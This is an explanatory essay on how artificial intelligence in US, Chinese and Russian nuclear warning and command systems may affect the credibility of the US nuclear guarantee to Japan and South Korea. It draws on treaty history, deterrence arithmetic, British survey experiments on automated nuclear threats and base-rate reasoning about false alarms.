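# AI in Nuclear Forces and the US Nuclear Guarantee to Japan and South Korea

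## The US nuclear guarantee to Japan and South Korea

The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea with all of its military forces, including nuclear weapons. Neither ally has nuclear weapons, but their neighbors China, Russia and North Korea do. Specialists call this arrangement extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to use its own forces to prevent an attack on an ally. It is better known as the nuclear umbrella. Madelyn Creedon, who helped run the agency that maintains US warheads, writes in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that Washington also meant its guarantees to dissuade allies from building their own nuclear weapons. Both Tokyo and Seoul have considered doing so from time to time.

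The United States, China and Russia are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces, including to systems that watch for nuclear attack and control nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea therefore depend on US forces that are changing in ways the two allies do not control and mostly cannot see.

### What the treaties contain

Neither country's defence treaty with the United States mentions nuclear weapons. Payne, Scheber and Guthe point out in *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Assurance for Allies in Northeast Asia* (2010) that the same is true for every country under the American nuclear umbrella. In their account, the treaty is the formal basis for nuclear protection, but the nuclear part of the promise comes from outside it, mainly from what American leaders say and which forces they keep.

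The United States and South Korea signed their Mutual Defense Treaty in October 1953, two months after the armistice that stopped the Korean War. Each country recognizes that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area would endanger its own security and promises to respond, but the treaty does not specify how. It also gives the United States the right to station forces in and around South Korea, whose leaders saw the presence of American troops as essential proof of the commitment.

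The 1960 *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* with Japan has a similar but narrower clause in Article V. It applies to attacks "in the territories under the administration of Japan", so Japan has no duty to defend the American mainland. Each party would act "in accordance with its constitutional provisions and processes", which again leaves the response to the government in office.

The two governments exchanged notes on the day they signed the 1960 treaty. The notes require Washington to consult Tokyo before it makes major changes in the deployment of its forces into Japan or in their equipment, or uses bases there for combat elsewhere. Bringing in nuclear weapons would be a major change in equipment on any ordinary reading, but the 1960 documents don't address nuclear weapons more directly than that. The requirement doesn't cover American nuclear forces based outside Japan or the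 software that helps to run them. For those, Tokyo has only the general undertaking in Article IV to consult on how the treaty is working and whenever a threat to Japan's security arises.

### How the guarantee grew

The United States stationed nuclear weapons in South Korea before it began regularly pledging nuclear protection. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations considered using nuclear weapons during the Korean War and threatened to do so. The United States then kept nuclear weapons in the country continuously from 1958 to 1991. *A history of US nuclear weapons in South Korea* (Kristensen and Norris, 2017) puts the peak at about 950 warheads in 1967.

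The stock then shrank for more than two decades. Kristensen, working from declassified US records, counts about 540 warheads in 1976 and about 150 in 1985. South Korean confidence in the United States was already low after the American withdrawal from Vietnam and cuts in US troops on the peninsula. Shortly after the fall of Saigon in 1975, the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said publicly that the United States would carefully consider using tactical nuclear weapons if South Korea's defence required them, and that it would be unwise to test American reactions. His successors have repeated the nuclear pledge at each annual meeting with the South Korean defence minister since 1978, including during the years when the warheads were being withdrawn.

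In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, from nearly all overseas locations. About 100 warheads remained in South Korea at the time, and the last of them were gone by December.

Seoul has since paid close attention to how the guarantee is worded. Less than two weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, South Korean officials insisted that the annual communiqué promise "the extended deterrence offered by the U.S. nuclear umbrella" instead of "a nuclear umbrella". In 2009 the United States widened the formula to include conventional strike and missile defence. Payne and colleagues saw a drawback as well as a benefit in this change. Extended deterrence had long meant nuclear retaliation, so the broader list might indicate that Washington intended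 to rely less on nuclear forces. According to South Korean press reports, Seoul also asked in 2006 how the United States would retaliate, and with which weapons. American officials have been reluctant to answer such questions because a detailed pledge could commit them to particular options in advance.

In the latest communiqué, the U.S. Department of Defense's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (November 2025), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, commits "the full range of U.S. defense capabilities, including nuclear capabilities". The US and South Korea have postponed their next meeting until early 2027, according to Bahk's *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026). But American officials repeated the commitment in June 2026 at a session of the two countries' Nuclear Consultative Group, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal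 of NK denuclearization*.

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, and in January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato went to Washington to ask for protection. President Lyndon Johnson replied, "You have my assurance." An article in Military Strategy Magazine treats this reply as the first explicit American commitment to extend its nuclear umbrella to Japan. The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008) uses diplomatic records to recount the exchange and a talk about a day later, in which Sato raised immediate nuclear retaliation against China with the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and suggested that weapons at sea could be used for it.

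Sato then made the US nuclear umbrella part of Japanese policy. He is best known for the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. He worried that these restricted Japan too much, so in February 1968 he included them in a four-pillar policy that also called for reliance on the American deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of U.S. Decision-making on Nuclear Weapons in Japan* (2019) adds that parliament adopted the three principles by resolution in 1971 and that they have no legal force.

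Japan was less strict about nuclear weapons in practice than in principle. The United States governed the Japanese island of Okinawa until 1972 and stored nuclear weapons there, probably close to 1,000 at any given time, according to History News Network's *Could Japan Ever Become a Nuclear Weapons State?*. It removed them at Tokyo's request when the island returned to Japanese rule. Edwin Reischauer, a former US ambassador, caused an uproar in 1981 when he acknowledged that American warships carrying nuclear weapons regularly called at Japanese ports. The current US pledge to Japan closely matches the one to South Korea. At the allies' regular deterrence talks in June 2026, the United States reaffirmed that it would defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, "including nuclear", according to Gokmen's *Japan seeks US dialogue with China, Russia* (2026).

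### The forces behind the promise today

No American nuclear weapons remain in Japan or South Korea. Kristensen notes in *Nuclear Hiccup in South Korea* that the fighter aircraft at Kunsan, an American air base in South Korea, lost their nuclear role in 1991. Creedon writes that the only American nuclear weapons now deployed to the Indo-Pacific are on ballistic-missile submarines. Long-range bombers can fly in from bases elsewhere, and the United States sends them on visits to show its commitment. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the American interior make up the rest of the strategic force.

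The United States is replacing its nuclear delivery systems, but most of the replacements are late. Kristensen and Korda report in *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that the new ICBM is at least four years behind schedule and the new class of ballistic-missile submarine about 17 months. The United States also plans to put a limited number of nuclear-armed cruise missiles on attack submarines by 2032, mainly for the Indo-Pacific.

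Japan and South Korea can see little of the forces behind the US guarantee. They can observe occasional bomber flights, joint exercises and official statements. Submarines on patrol must stay hidden, even from allies, to do their job, so Tokyo and Seoul have to take the submarines' survival largely on trust.

### Whom the allies fear, and what those states have

Seoul's main worry is North Korea. The November 2025 communiqué focuses on the North's advancing nuclear and missile forces and the help it gets from Russia; it mentions peace across the Taiwan Strait but does not name China. Tokyo worries about both North Korea and China. In the June 2026 talks, Japanese and American officials discussed China's "dramatic and opaque" nuclear build-up as well as North Korea's programme. They also rejected Russia's position that North Korea's nuclear status is a closed issue, according to The Korea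 Times' *US, Japan reaffirm commitment to N. Korea's 'complete denuclearization'* (2026). Russia adds to the threat to both allies because it supports North Korea militarily and diplomatically and is itself a nuclear-armed neighbour.

The table gives SIPRI's estimates of usable warheads in January 2026. SIPRI estimates that the United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads, or some 8,100. The table's American figure of about 3,700 is that total minus Russia's 4,400.

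| State | Estimated warheads | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Many on high alert |
| United States | about 3,700 | Many on high alert |
| China | about 620 | Mostly in storage; perhaps up to 34 deployed |
| North Korea | about 60 | Fissile material for at least 30 more |

These numbers are less certain than they look. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, and SIPRI says only that North Korea has "possibly" assembled around 60. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, ending the official declarations that outsiders used to check their estimates.

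China's arsenal, which had about 600 warheads a year earlier, is growing faster than any other. Creedon writes that it could reach 1,500 by the mid-2030s. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Even so, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has now.

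### The basic concepts of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that the attack would fail or bring losses too great to justify it. The threat succeeds only as long as nobody has to carry it out. A South Korean participant in a 2009 meeting of American and South Korean specialists said that using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula was unacceptable, but threatening to use them was fine.

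Assurance means convincing the ally, rather than the adversary, that the guarantor will keep its promise. The 2006 rewording, for example, changed no weapon or war plan, and South Korean officials had demanded it for their own confidence. According to Payne and colleagues, assurance for Seoul rests on five things: the general relationship, the formal alliance, official statements, forces stationed nearby, and joint exercises and operations. A guarantor can convince one audience but not the other, so a threat might thoroughly deter Pyongyang even if Seoul still doubts it.

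This doubt is about decoupling, in which the guarantor stops treating an ally's security as its own because it fears for its own cities. If North Korea attacked Seoul and had missiles that could reach Los Angeles, an American president who retaliated would put Los Angeles at risk, and South Koreans may wonder whether any president would do so. A brief from ISDP (2026), a Stockholm institute, describes this as a long-standing concern among US allies in the region. North Korea's Hwasong-20 ICBM, unveiled in 2025, makes the concern more pressing.

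The risk the United States takes in protecting Japan and South Korea depends partly on how well each side's nuclear weapons can survive an attack. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate, and American ballistic-missile submarines are the standard example. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The new American B61-13 bomb fits that purpose, since its designers intend it for "certain harder and large-area military targets". When one side is good at counterforce, it threatens the other's second-strike force and gives the other side reason to hide its weapons better, build more of them or prepare to fire sooner.

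The last of these is launch on warning, in which a state launches its retaliation on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land. China is developing such an option and calls it "early warning counterstrike". It protects missiles that an attacker might destroy in their silos, but the state must decide within minutes whether to launch, based on sensor data that could be wrong.

Those data travel through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. It includes satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radio links to submerged submarines. South Korea receives limited information from the American system through the Shared Early Warning System, which the US and South Korean defence ministers welcomed in 2025 as a way to deliver missile warnings to Seoul.

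With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot be used unless a person approves. If software reads the satellite data and reports a launch from North Korea, the report may set off alarms and wake officials, but the United States does not launch a missile until someone with the authority orders it. This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because the person who approves may know only what software has shown them about the attack.

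### The kinds of military AI

Four kinds of AI matter here, and they fail in different ways. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It can estimate the probability that a vehicle under trees in a satellite image is a missile launcher, or that an underwater sound comes from a submarine, but it can raise false alarms and miss real targets. A predictive model uses past records to estimate what comes next, such as when a component will wear out or which road a launcher will take. It is least reliable where records are sparse, and there are none of a war between nuclear powers. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can condense thousands of intelligence reports or draft options for a commander, but their fluent text can contain factual errors. Autonomous vehicles steer themselves, often using classifiers to identify what is around them. An uncrewed boat might follow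 a submarine for weeks, and the submarine's owner would have to guess the boat's purpose.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how far nuclear forces have adopted AI. Kristensen and Korda say it is clear that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems. They add that it is generally assumed to be used mostly for supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

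In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Averting AI Armageddon*, by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues. The paper divides the dangers into three areas. The first is NC3, where AI may change what leaders learn of an attack and how quickly. The second is the structure of the nuclear balance, meaning whether each side's forces could survive a first strike. AI that finds hidden missiles or submarines would belong here. The third is entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems, which may make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. For example, an AI-enabled conventional strike on a missile base could look like an attack on nuclear forces if the base also held nuclear missiles.

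Stokes and colleagues argue that the risk within each area depends on what role people keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The scheme is useful because it separates the different cases covered by the phrase "AI in nuclear weapons." A program that schedules submarine repairs and one that interprets radar tracks during a crisis both count as AI in nuclear forces, but only the second could plausibly mislead a president.

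CNAS wrote mainly about rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. It discussed Japan and South Korea as allies that Washington should consult closely about how AI will shape extended deterrence. That advice assumes AI could affect the US nuclear guarantee, and it could either strengthen or weaken it. Better warning might give a president more time and make the guarantee easier to honor, while a faster or more error-prone crisis might make a president more reluctant to take risks for South Korea or Japan. The question is which uses of AI, and in whose forces, would have each effect.

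## Why higher nuclear risk can weaken a promise to an ally

Suppose North Korea attacks South Korea and an American president has to decide whether to fight. Three quantities bear on the decision. V is what the United States would lose by letting the ally fall, including its bases there, its trade and its standing with other allies. C is the cost of a nuclear strike on American cities, and p is the chance that fighting leads to one. A president who weighs one loss against the other keeps the promise only if

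V > p × C

Dividing both sides by C turns this into a limit on risk: the promise fails once p exceeds V/C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 10 and C is 200, in any unit of loss. The limit is 10/200, or 5 per cent. If p is 3 per cent, the expected loss from fighting is 6, which is less than 10, and the president fights. If p rises to 6 per cent, the expected loss is 12 and the president stays out, even though the treaty, the troops and the value of the ally have not changed. Halving C to 100, perhaps with better missile defences, doubles the limit to 10 per cent, and the president would fight at a risk of 6 per cent.

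Nobody can measure V, and presidents probably don't reason this neatly. The formula is still useful for seeing whether a change makes a president more or less likely to keep the promise. Under the formula, a small rise in p can change the decision when the risk is already near the limit, but makes no difference when the risk is far below it.

The formula assumes that fighting would certainly save the ally and that staying out would carry no risk. If fighting had only an even chance of success, V would count for only half as much and the limit would fall to 2.5 per cent. If staying out carried a 2 per cent risk, because a war in Korea might spread anyway, only the extra risk from fighting would count, and the president would accept a p of up to 7 per cent. The effect of an AI fault on the president's choice therefore depends on when the fault is likely to occur. One that appears only when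 American forces are in combat raises p alone, but one that makes accidental nuclear war slightly more likely whatever the president decides adds to both risks and leaves the choice unchanged.

Allies feared decoupling long before AI. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Such doubts arise, according to van Hooft (2026) in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, because a war would threaten the existence of the ally, and probably of the aggressor, but not of the guarantor. An ocean separates the United States from both, so it can choose to stay out.

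Van Hooft describes three American remedies, each of which changes a different term in the formula. Stationing troops on allied soil raises V, because an attack on the ally then kills Americans. Strong conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons lower p, at least in theory, by giving a president options other than surrender or all-out nuclear war. Missile defence and counterforce lower C by reducing the number of enemy warheads that would arrive. But China and Russia have responded to American missile defences with new delivery systems, which raise C again. AI might raise p by causing errors in warning systems, or lower C by improving the tracking of hidden missiles.

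### The adversary's sum

A nuclear war would also be a disaster for the adversary. Let G be what the adversary hopes to gain and D what it would lose in a nuclear war. An adversary that expects the United States to fight attacks only if G is greater than p × D. If G is 8 and D is 200, which are also invented figures, the adversary's limit is 4 per cent. The table compares this with the American limit of 5 per cent.

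| Chance that fighting goes nuclear | American choice | Adversary's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Fight (expected cost 6, stake 10) | Attack (expected cost 6, gain 8) | War, with the ally defended |
| 4.5% | Fight (expected cost 9, stake 10) | Hold back (expected cost 9, gain 8) | No attack |
| 6% | Stay out (expected cost 12, stake 10) | Attack, expecting no American response | The ally fights alone |

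Raising the risk from 3 to 4.5 per cent makes the ally safer, but at 6 per cent the United States would no longer fight for it. If the adversary valued its gain at 15, it would accept a risk of up to 7.5 per cent, and any risk high enough to deter it would also deter the United States. More nuclear risk therefore strengthens the guarantee only if the adversary would back down at a lower risk than the United States would.

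It is hard to say which side would accept more risk. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes a Chinese strategist who says that territory in East Asia is a vital interest for China, while the United States mainly has the credibility of its commitments at stake. If Chinese leaders see a war over Taiwan or the disputed Senkaku Islands that way, they will accept more risk than an American president, and extra risk works against Japan. North Korea's leaders would probably not survive a nuclear war, which gives them a strong reason not to start one. But they might accept almost any risk if they thought they were about to lose power anyway.

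In practice the adversary can't be sure what a president will do, which helps the ally. In the last row of the table, the adversary attacks because it is certain that the United States will stay out. If it saw a 70 per cent chance of an American response, its expected loss would be 70 per cent of 12, or 8.4, and it would still hold back.

### Risk as a threat

The American economist Thomas Schelling based his account of nuclear threats on this shared danger. A threat to deliberately launch a nuclear attack on an enemy that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. In 1960, Schelling proposed a solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still take steps, such as putting forces on alert, that make it more likely to start by accident or loss of control.

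Schwartz and Horowitz retell Schelling's example of two mountaineers tied together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump, which would kill them both. The other doesn't believe the threat. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, where either might slip, the second may give in. Schelling called such a contest a "competition in risk taking". In the terms used above, one side raises p on purpose and bets that the other side's limit is lower than its own.

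The climber at the edge works as a threat because both climbers can see the edge. Faulty software may create a risk that only one side can see. If American officials knew that their warning system was prone to false alarms in a crisis and Chinese officials did not, the president's estimate of the risk, p, would rise and Beijing's would not. The president would become more reluctant to fight, but China would be no more deterred. If the fault became public, it would frighten both sides and the ally. *US Extended Deterrence* (2016), an article in a US Air Force journal, makes the general point that the guarantee depends on how allies and adversaries see American credibility, even if Americans think they should see it differently.

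### What the ally fears

An ally cannot decide whether the US president fights. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described its position as a choice between the fear of abandonment, in which the guarantor fails to defend it, and the fear of entrapment, in which the guarantor's quarrels pull it into a war it did not choose. Steps that ease one fear tend to aggravate the other. If Japan binds itself more closely to American war plans, it has less reason to fear that Washington will desert it in a crisis, but more reason to fear a war over Taiwan. Van Hooft reports that European allies alternated between these fears during the Cold War, afraid at one time that the United States would leave them and at another that it would fight a nuclear war confined to Europe.

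A rise in p makes both fears worse. The United States becomes less likely to defend the ally, and if it does, the war is more likely to turn nuclear in the ally's region. An ally could therefore object to a risky American AI system for either reason, and its officials might disagree about which.

Washington also has reasons to keep its promise a little vague, although Seoul has asked for a clear one since 2006. Benson's *Constructing International Security* discusses moral hazard, in which a protected state picks fights because another state has promised to help. Blankenship adds that a guarantor gives up bargaining power when it reassures an ally, because it can no longer threaten to leave.

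Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, thought a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but the allies needed 95 per cent to feel reassured. He was still explaining this "Healey theorem" two decades later in GBH's *Interview with Denis Healey, 1986* (1986). His figures were a quip, but the arithmetic works with the numbers above. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation that inflicts a loss of 200 gives the adversary an expected loss of 10, more than the 8 it would gain by attacking. Even with a 95 per cent guarantee, the ally still has a one-in-twenty chance of facing the enemy alone.

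If Healey was right, AI could damage assurance well before it damaged deterrence, because South Korea would notice a small drop in the promise's credibility that would hardly change North Korea's calculations.

Santoro and Glosserman thought his remark was out of date for Asia. The allies they met in 2016 trusted the United States to respond but worried that North Korea and China did not believe it would. One Japanese participant was confident that the United States would retaliate after a North Korean attack, but expected to be dead by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) had raised a related objection to keeping an old nuclear cruise missile in service just to reassure Tokyo, arguing that a weapon reassures Japan only if it also helps deter Japan's enemies.

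The Carnegie point seems right about weapons, since Japanese officials can judge for themselves whether a missile is useful. But the confidence Santoro and Glosserman described among allies has not lasted. Ten years later, van Hooft found that American conduct had deeply shaken allies in both Europe and East Asia. For now, Healey's view that allies are harder to reassure than adversaries are to deter seems the better guide.

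### Tied hands and sunk costs

A guarantor can try to show that it will keep its promise in two ways. It can tie its hands, which means arranging to be worse off later if it breaks its word. A public treaty does this, because a president who ignored it would lose face at home and with every other ally. Or it can sink costs, which means spending resources now, whether or not a war comes, as the United States did when it shipped warheads to South Korea.

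Tied hands raise V in the president's calculation, because abandoning the ally would now also mean a loss of reputation. Sunk costs don't change the calculation, because the money is gone whether or not the president defends the ally. They can only serve as evidence that V was already high.

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared the effects of formal alliances and foreign nuclear deployments, using data on deployments from 1950 to 2000. States with a formal alliance with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, but hosting that power's nuclear weapons did not lower the likelihood further. In a summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), they count 23 deployments and report that alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks far better than alliances with non-nuclear states. They conclude that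 weapons kept offshore should protect an ally as well as weapons on its soil.

This is encouraging for Japan and South Korea, which have had only the offshore kind for decades, but it needs some caution. Nuclear powers did not choose their allies at random, and they may have sent weapons to the places in most danger, which would hide any protection the weapons gave. Twenty-three deployments is also a small sample. Fuhrmann and Sechser counted attacks, so their result is about deterrence and can't show whether a government in Seoul feels safer with warheads nearby.

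The two Asian treaties are loosely worded, which leaves the United States fairly free to decide how to respond. Presidents have good reason to want that freedom, because a promise with no way out could commit the country to a war it would regret. The most extreme way to give up that freedom would be to let a computer launch the weapons.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether letting a computer launch nuclear weapons would make a nuclear threat more convincing. Following Schelling, Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a human leader may back down at the last moment because nuclear war is irrational, but a machine launches when its conditions are met unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences.

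The researchers ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first used 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

All the respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In another, Putin adds that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the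 order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. In a milder version, Putin warns NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons.

In the first experiment, respondents who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about human control. They were also more inclined to back down. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about human control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent in each group supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but had no significant effect on how threatening respondents found Russia or on their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament.

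The first experiment told people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, from the second experiment. Automated threats were still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs read the softer wording, and each of them saw every version of the threat. *Out of the Loop*, the earlier draft of the study, gives their average answers:

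| Question | Warning without nuclear threat | Nuclear threat, human launch | Nuclear threat, automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat barely changed what the MPs believed Russia would do or how much they feared an accident, but it lowered support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points. On the full scale, the drop was only 0.18 of a point. Making the threat openly nuclear had a larger effect than automating it. An automated nuclear threat cut support by 13.3 percentage points compared with the vague warning.

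In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems fair. The most consistent result is that the public found automated threats more credible. The result for MPs is more interesting because they are closer to real decisions, but it comes from 117 people, and one of the two main measures showed no effect.

### What the experiments can say about Asia

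The British respondents were in the guarantor's position. Their nuclear-armed country had a treaty duty to defend a smaller ally, and an enemy was threatening their country if it did. The closest Asian parallel is members of the US Congress deciding whether to help Japan or South Korea under a nuclear threat from China or North Korea. The experiments give some support to this section's argument in that situation, because a more frightening threat made some people less willing to defend an ally.

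The formula doesn't explain the MPs' responses well, though. It predicts that support falls because p rises, but the MPs' estimates of p barely moved. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought that an automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the first is, AI could weaken a guarantee by making leaders less certain of the risk, even if their best guess stayed the same.

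The experiments included no Estonian, Japanese or South Korean participants, so they provide no direct evidence about assurance. They also did not test an automated American threat made on an ally's behalf. In theory, such a threat could deter better because a president could not back out, but the ally would have to live beside the likely target of an accidental launch. The United States, however, has publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons.

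The British results may not hold in the United States, because Americans are farther from the fighting and their alliances in Asia are separate bilateral treaties without NATO's collective pledge. Studying ordinary citizens is less of a problem than it may appear, because officials evidently take some notice of what voters will accept. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear enemy.

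In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to prove. It would not show its enemies the source code, and if automated threats work, it has good reason to pretend to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can have some effect even if the other side only partly believes it, but they did not vary the degree of belief in the experiments.

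In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected risky automation to appeal most to states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike. North Korea, with its small arsenal and much stronger enemies, fits that description better than Russia does. The obvious next experiment would test how American voters or lawmakers respond to an automated threat from Pyongyang.

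## AI in nuclear warning and command

No government has admitted to letting software launch a nuclear weapon without human approval. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision. But those people will rely on reports from satellites, radars, analysts and advisers, and AI can affect all of these. A software error could therefore lead a government to start a war even if it kept its promise of human control.

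### From sensor to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of American NC3, taken from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, relaying the president's orders and managing the forces.

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine over North Korea. Software compares the brightness and path of the flame with those of known missiles and estimates where the missile will land. Minutes later, ground radars detect the missile and measure it separately. Duty officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, then state how confident they are that the attack is real. If the missile appears to threaten the United States, commanders call the president, describe the attack and present options that planners prepared in advance.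 Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The order goes out in code to missile, bomber and submarine crews, who check that it is authentic before acting.

At the start of this chain, a classifier could tell a missile's flame from a forest fire or sunlight on clouds. Further along, a language model could summarize intelligence for the duty officers, and other software could reroute messages around damaged links. An error early in the chain is the most dangerous because everyone later works from it.

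Hays describes two rules that govern the whole system. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. These rules are stringent, but a launch based on a false warning could satisfy both. If a president believed the warning and ordered a launch, the launch would be fully authorized and the weapons would work.

### What the United States, China and Russia are known to use

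The evidence is best for the United States, whose generals testify to Congress about their plans. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. This technology may not involve machine learning, since ordinary software with fixed rules can do much of the detection and tracking.

Much of the network dates from the Cold War, and the United States is only now replacing its analog parts with digital ones. Hays expects the new equipment to be faster and easier to connect with other systems, but also more vulnerable to cyberattack. US Strategic Command formally leads the work, but several organizations share responsibility for it. They must also integrate it with a wider Pentagon effort to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI in a conventional network could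 therefore influence nuclear warning even if no one had decided to put AI into a nuclear system.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, so his promise covered more than the launch itself.

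Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI for nuclear operations has so far been "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention that work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications networks. Automated warning is well established in the United States, and AI to defend the networks is at least under way. The public record contains plans for AI that informs nuclear decisions, but no good evidence that such a system is in service.

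There is less evidence on China, and most of it comes from its rival, the United States. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. With these satellites, its large ground-based radars and its new silo fields, China has most of what it needs for the "early warning counterstrike" described earlier, although most of its warheads are still in storage.

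Outsiders can only infer how much AI these Chinese systems contain. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The fear described in the title gives China a reason to launch sooner. The studies are evidence of what Chinese military researchers worry about, but they don't establish what software China's warning centres run. With or without AI, China's warning system is newer than the American and Russian ones, so there has been less time to discover its faults.

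Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, which is often called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it works. Leaders who fear an attack switch the system on. It then checks for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions and tests whether its links to the military leadership still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

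Perimeter is therefore semi-automatic. It can also make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is unsure about a warning can switch it on and wait, knowing that Russia could still retaliate if the leadership died. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. There is good evidence that Perimeter exists, but its present condition is unclear, and nobody outside Russia has shown that it uses modern AI. It doesn't need modern AI, because a short list of fixed rules is enough to run it.

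Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand too. Two former US officials whom Schneider interviewed in *Nukes and AI* think Washington has less need of one than Moscow. An American dead hand would also do little for Japan and South Korea, because it would respond to an attack that destroyed the leadership in Washington, whereas the allies worry that a living president might choose not to fight.

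### False alarms

Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent warning system will be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is none. These numbers are invented, but they favour the system.

Now take a million such occasions. There would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other 999,900 occasions it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm means an attack is therefore

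99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

An officer who knew only that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might believe that most of its alarms were real. Improving detection hardly helps, because even if the system caught every attack, about 91 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

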